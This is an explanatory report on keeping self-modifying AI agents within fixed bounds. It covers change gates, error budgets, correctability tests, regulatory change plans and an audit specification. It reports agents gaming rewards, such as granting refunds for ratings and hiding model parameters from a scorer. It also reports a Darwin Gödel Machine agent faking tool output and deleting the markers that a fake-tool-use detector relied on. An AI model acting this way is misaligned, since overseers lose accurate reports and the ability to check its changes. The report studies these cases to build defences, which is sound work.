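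Safety fell gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves. But a simulated customer-service agent that accumulated memories stayed stable for about 50 rounds and then suddenly got worse. Before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A test at round 50 would have missed the problem, so auditors cannot rely on a gradual decline to warn them.

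These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones. A follow-up study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), tested newer models and found that unsafe tool reuse and bad lessons from memory persisted. Safety reminders gave only "superficial protection". The two studies share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication. The follow-up also found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not have become less safe through their interactions there. Self-modification can reduce safety, but it doesn't always do so.

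### Faked logs in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of the proofs that the theoretical Gödel machine requires. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent edit its own code, scored each new version on programming problems and kept the working versions in an archive as starting points for further edits. The agent's score on one set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

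Some versions produced false evidence about their own work. One agent, without running a testing tool, wrote text that looked like the tool's output and showed its code passing. The fake output stayed in its context, and the agent later treated it as proof that its changes worked.

The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from faking tool use. They scored new versions with a detector that looked for special markers, which the harness added to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. One version scored well by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The detector could no longer recognise fake tool use, so it reported none. The researchers found the trick because they had kept a record of every version and its changes.

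Although the agent could not modify the detector, it could modify the records the detector relied on. A change gate therefore needs protection for its inputs as well as its code, just as an auditor needs records that the agent did not write.

### Staying correctable

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that repeating every safety test after each change is not enough, because tests measure how an agent behaves now and a self-modifying agent can also change how it responds to future corrections. They want evidence that the agent remains "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of changes it can still take in new human information, such as a revised rule, and apply it beyond the example it was given.

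An agent could lose this ability without any hostile aim. It might discard a concept that the correction depends on, give corrections less weight than task rewards, or start rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. Suppose staff correct the payment agent after it accepts an emailed change to one supplier's bank details. A correctable agent becomes more careful about such emails from every supplier. A less correctable agent becomes careful only about that supplier, but both would pass a test that repeats the original case.

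Wang and colleagues propose giving an agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes. An auditor could give copies of the March and April versions the same 20 corrected invoices, then test both on 200 new invoices that require the same rule. If the March version gets 180 right and the April version gets 120, the agent has become harder to correct, even if both did equally well before the corrections. The auditor should also check that corrections from unauthorised people have no effect, since an agent that anyone can correct is easy to mislead.

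The experimental support for the argument is weak so far. Wang and colleagues trained two groups of small models on a synthetic sorting task, giving the second group 2.4 times as much training as the first. The groups reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. The same correction then improved the first group's accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44, a relative drop of about 12%. But results within each group varied by more than 0.3 points, several times the difference between the groups, and none of the models modified itself. Wang and colleagues present the study as an illustration and also cite earlier research in which neural networks gradually lost their ability to learn from new data.

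Wang and colleagues accept that fixed limits on what an agent can do are often the best immediate defence, and critics could argue that they are safer than relying on the agent's ability to learn. The £1,000 payment limit works however stubborn the agent becomes. But correctability matters for everything the company could not write into a limit in advance, such as a new type of fraud.

### Changes below the level that people review

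A company might require a person to approve every edit to its agent's instructions. People can read instructions and compare versions line by line. They can also read an agent's memories, but it is harder to predict how they will affect its decisions, and changes to weights are harder still to interpret. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that the parts that most affect behaviour are often the hardest for people to inspect. The approval rule would not have covered the memories that made the coding agent refuse fewer requests.

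Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's instructions also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and started with a self-description that told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent gather memories, and then put the original back. Another model rated how decisive its answers were on five difficult workplace tasks:

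- 2.0 with the original description and no memories
- 7.0 with the new description and memories
- 5.4 with the original description restored and the memories kept.

The share of the shift that survived was (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment was small, and it had no comparison agent that gathered memories under the original description. Simulated users repeatedly asked for speed and confidence while the agent was gathering memories, so the restored agent may have been following their preferences rather than its old self-description. In either case, restoring the instructions did not restore the earlier agent. A saved version meant for rollback has to include the memory, tools and weights from the same moment.

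Tallam thinks the main danger is a series of updates that are each reasonable but together lead to behaviour nobody authorised. Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss this, so the developer should also keep the original and compare every new version with it.

### The two-gate rule

The simplest change gate accepts any new version that scores higher than the old one on a test. If an agent can propose changes indefinitely, some version will eventually score higher by luck or by fitting quirks of the test. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a stricter rule that requires a minimum improvement and caps capacity.

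Capacity measures how flexible a family of possible versions is. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family could fit whatever the right answers were. A family with very high capacity can fit almost any test data, including random noise, so a good score is weak evidence of safety.

The rule works as follows:

1. Before looking at the test data, the developer fixes the family of versions that the agent may ever reach, with a capacity of at most K.
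2. The agent proposes a new version. The gate rejects it if it falls outside the family.
3. The gate measures the error of the old and new versions on test data that it has held back from training.
4. It accepts the new version only if the measured error has fallen by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which measured and true error are likely to differ for any version in the family, and τ is the smallest real improvement that the developer wants.

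Suppose ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the old version has a measured error of 12%. The new version must then have a measured error of 7% or less, which is 12% minus τ and twice ε, because both measurements could be off by up to ε. The new version's true error is at most 9% and the old version's is at least 10%, so the true error has fallen by at least 1 point.

The cap is needed because ε grows with capacity. It is roughly proportional to √((K + log(1/δ)) ÷ n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If K is the main term, a family with ten times the capacity needs about ten times as much test data for the same precision. The bound covers every version in the family at once, so the agent can propose any number of changes without increasing the chance that the bound fails. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which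 limits how many can be accepted. If τ is 1 percentage point, an agent that starts with a true error of 10% can make at most ten accepted changes.

These guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The test examples must be independent draws from the same unchanging source as the agent's real work. The developer must choose the family and thresholds without looking at the test data. If several parts of the agent can change together, the cap must cover all the combinations together, not just each version separately, because many simple versions can form a very flexible family. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate a usable capacity limit for realistic agents. If an agent can write arbitrary programs, a developer would have to restrict the allowed changes heavily for the theorem to apply.

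The rule also protects only what the test measures. A gate that scored the coding agent only on software problems could have accepted the memories that almost halved its refusals.

### Protecting what the agent already does well

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different pair of conditions. A change to the harness must produce a minimum gain on tasks the agent used to fail, and the average change in performance on tasks it used to complete, whether up or down, must stay below a limit.

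Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and the gate allows an average change of 5 percentage points on the other 80%. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The gains on failed tasks must therefore add more than 4 points to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error.

Refusals could still fall sharply under such a gate. If correct refusals make up 5% of the tasks the agent used to handle correctly, losing half of them lowers the average by only 2.5 percentage points, well inside the limit. The developer needs a separate limit for refusals. Cai and colleagues sketch an extension that protects groups of tasks in this way, but their main guarantees concern the average reward, not safety.

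A strict gate also rejects many good changes. In an experiment with data-science programming, agents generated 288 outputs intended as changes to the harness, and the gate accepted two. When Cai and colleagues ran extra tests on separate tasks, about a third of the 288 appeared to meet the target, including both accepted ones. The gate had rejected one change because the original 48 validation tasks left too much uncertainty, but the extra tests gave strong evidence that it was a real improvement.

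This problem gets worse as the agent improves. Cai and colleagues prove that if the agent can gain at most 1 percentage point instead of 10, the minimum number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least tenfold. A developer with a nearly perfect agent may then have to run many more tests, stop making changes or loosen the gate's thresholds. An auditor should check whether the developer has changed those thresholds.

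### Certificates that are valid at any stopping time

An ordinary test keeps its 5% error rate only if the tester fixes the number of tasks in advance. A tester who instead checks the results after every task and stops as soon as they look good will accept bad changes too often. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate no matter when the tester stops.

One way to build such a test is to bet on the new version. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the tester ignores ties. The tester starts with £1 and each time bets half of the money, at even odds, that the new version will do better. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better than the old one, its chance of winning each comparison is at most one half, so the tester cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20. A gate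 that accepts the change only at £20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results. The fastest way to reach £20 is to win eight times in a row, which brings the money to about £25.60.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that uses tests of this general kind. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can change only its harness and a small component that chooses between strategies. For each proposed harness change, a gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the improvement that holds no matter when testing stops. It then subtracts an allowance for how much the change shifts the agent's results. If the bound is too low, the gate keeps the old version. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision, the measurements and how much of a fixed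 error budget the gate has used.

### Working out an error budget

The gate needs an error budget because a small error rate per test can make at least one error likely over many tests. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful changes, and the gate has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

If the error rate is 0.05% for each of the 100 tests, the chances add up to 5%, so the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. If they are independent, the chance is about 4.9%.

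Making the test a hundred times stricter takes less than a hundred times as much evidence. In the betting example, the money must reach £2,000 instead of £20, and the quickest route takes 19 wins in a row instead of eight.

An agent that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of proposals over which to divide the budget. Sengupta gives the kth test that draws on the budget a share of

δₖ = δ₀ ÷ (3.39 × k × log²(k + 1)),

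where δ₀ is the total budget and log is the natural logarithm. With a total of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but later changes need stronger evidence. The gate has to keep the count itself, because an agent that could reset it would get a new budget each time.

The results do not yet show that such gates keep agents safe. On 52 software problems, Sengupta reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 solved 34 with most of the system's algorithms switched on and 29 with all of them off. With GLM 5.2, the figures were 28 and 24. These runs left out the gate for harness changes, which took about 90 minutes a round, compared with about seven for the other scheduled components combined.

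When Sengupta ran that gate alone, it accepted no changes, so the agent ran in effectively the same configuration that had solved 29 problems, yet it solved 36. If luck can move the score by seven, gains of four or five from single runs are weak evidence. Sengupta also leaves open whether the combined guarantees still hold when an agent generates its own proposals and data.

### A design with a protected gate

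*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent, built by one independent researcher, that combines several of these safeguards. The agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools, skills, memory and procedure for improving itself, but it cannot write to the kernel, a separate part of the system that holds the scoring programs, hidden test data, budget, version history and gate.

A proposed change goes through these checks:

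- It may alter at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and must leave the kernel's files identical to the last byte.
- The kernel tests it on tasks that the agent has used for improvement and on tasks held back from it. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.
- If it gains more than 0.3, a person must review it before it takes effect, since a very large gain may mean that the agent has exploited the scorer.

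The kernel keeps every version, so the operator can return to an earlier one.

The gate has judged only one change that the system derived from its own experience. The agent had written four pieces of advice for itself, such as not repeating searches that earlier notes had already covered. The new version scored 0.944 on the first set of tasks, up from 0.927, and 1.000 on the held-back set, the same as before. It cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. One correct rejection based on cost doesn't show whether the gate would catch an unsafe change.

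The tolerance of 0.03 could also let the agent get worse in small steps. If the gate compares each new version only with the one it would replace, ten accepted changes could each lose 0.03, for a total loss of 0.3. Comparing each new version with the original as well would prevent this.

Ganesan reports four cases in which agents exploited the scoring of research problems. In one, the goal was to build the smallest possible model that could add numbers. An agent turned four of the model's adjustable parameters into constants in the program, where the scorer did not count them, and reported a model with a single parameter. In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick, one in its notebook and the other when asked about risks. Reading an agent's notes is therefore an easy extra check, though an agent could leave the trick out. Even with hidden test data, two scoring programs remained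 exploitable for a full round before Ganesan fixed them.

Independent checks can all miss the same error too. In another run, an agent wrote a scoring program that ranked worse answers above better ones. The kernel tested the program on known cases, a second agent tried to break it, and a third checked the final answer without seeing the program. All three missed the error because they checked whether the program accepted valid answers and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly. An auditor can test a change gate for this mistake by submitting one version known to be better than the current one and another known to be worse.

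### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Makers of medical software also need to change products after regulators have checked them. A 2022 law lets manufacturers in the United States include a predetermined change control plan when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

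For example, a plan for software that detects skin cancer could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from more clinics if each new version meets fixed accuracy standards on separate test images. Under that plan, the manufacturer could not extend the software to another disease.

The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for high-risk systems, which normally need a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

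The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device. But for most high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes beforehand. A claim that a change was "planned" under the Act can therefore rest only on the provider's own assessment.

Both approaches also require the developer to describe changes before they happen, which is difficult when an agent invents its own tools. The developer cannot list every future tool but can specify what kinds of tools the agent may write, which permissions they may have and which tests they must pass. Anything outside that description would need a new review.

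### Rewriting "changes itself only within fixed bounds"

The company could make this claim about its payment agent: "In March, every change to the agent's instructions, memory or helper tools passed version 4 of our change gate before it took effect, and no other part of the agent changed." Before the auditor reads any records, the company would fix these terms:

| Element | What the company specifies |
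|---|---|
| What may change | The agent's instructions, its memory, and helper tools that have no access to the network or to passwords |
| What may not change | The model's weights, the rest of the harness, the permission checker and payment limits, the agent's accounts and permissions, the logging system, and the gate with its tests and thresholds |
| Who runs the gate | A security team, on a server that the agent cannot write to. The auditor supplies the hidden test tasks and keeps a copy of the thresholds |
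| Acceptance rule | The new version must show no loss beyond a set limit, compared with both the current version and the original, on separate tests of payments, refusals and response to corrections. The chance of any wrong acceptance during the year must stay below 5%. A person reviews unusually large gains |
| Records and writers | The gate's server records every proposal and decision. The server that starts the agent records a fingerprint of each part before every task. The model's supplier confirms which version of the weights it ran |
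| Decision rule | Contradicted if the agent ran with a part that the gate had not approved, if a forbidden part changed, or if the gate broke its own acceptance rule. Supported if the records cover every task in March and show none of these. Otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record |
| When old evidence lapses | Test results for the whole agent lapse with each accepted change, unless the gate has repeated those tests on the new version. All of them lapse if the supplier changes the weights |

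Memory needs special treatment because the agent may add to it during every task. The company could hold new memories in a separate store and let the agent use them only after the gate has tested them as a batch. Smaller batches make it easier to find the memory that caused a problem, but they require more tests, and each test uses part of the error budget.

The auditor should test the gate as well as its records. If the security team's gate rejects 300 out of 300 planted harmful changes, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate for changes of that kind below about 1%. The planted changes should include some that look harmless, such as a summary of successful strategies that makes the agent less likely to refuse.

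Some evidence can remain valid after a change. The proof of the £1,000 limit still holds when the agent rewrites its instructions, and the list of accounts that can edit the permission checker stays accurate until someone changes the permissions. A measured refusal rate depends on the whole agent, so the company has to measure it again after a change.
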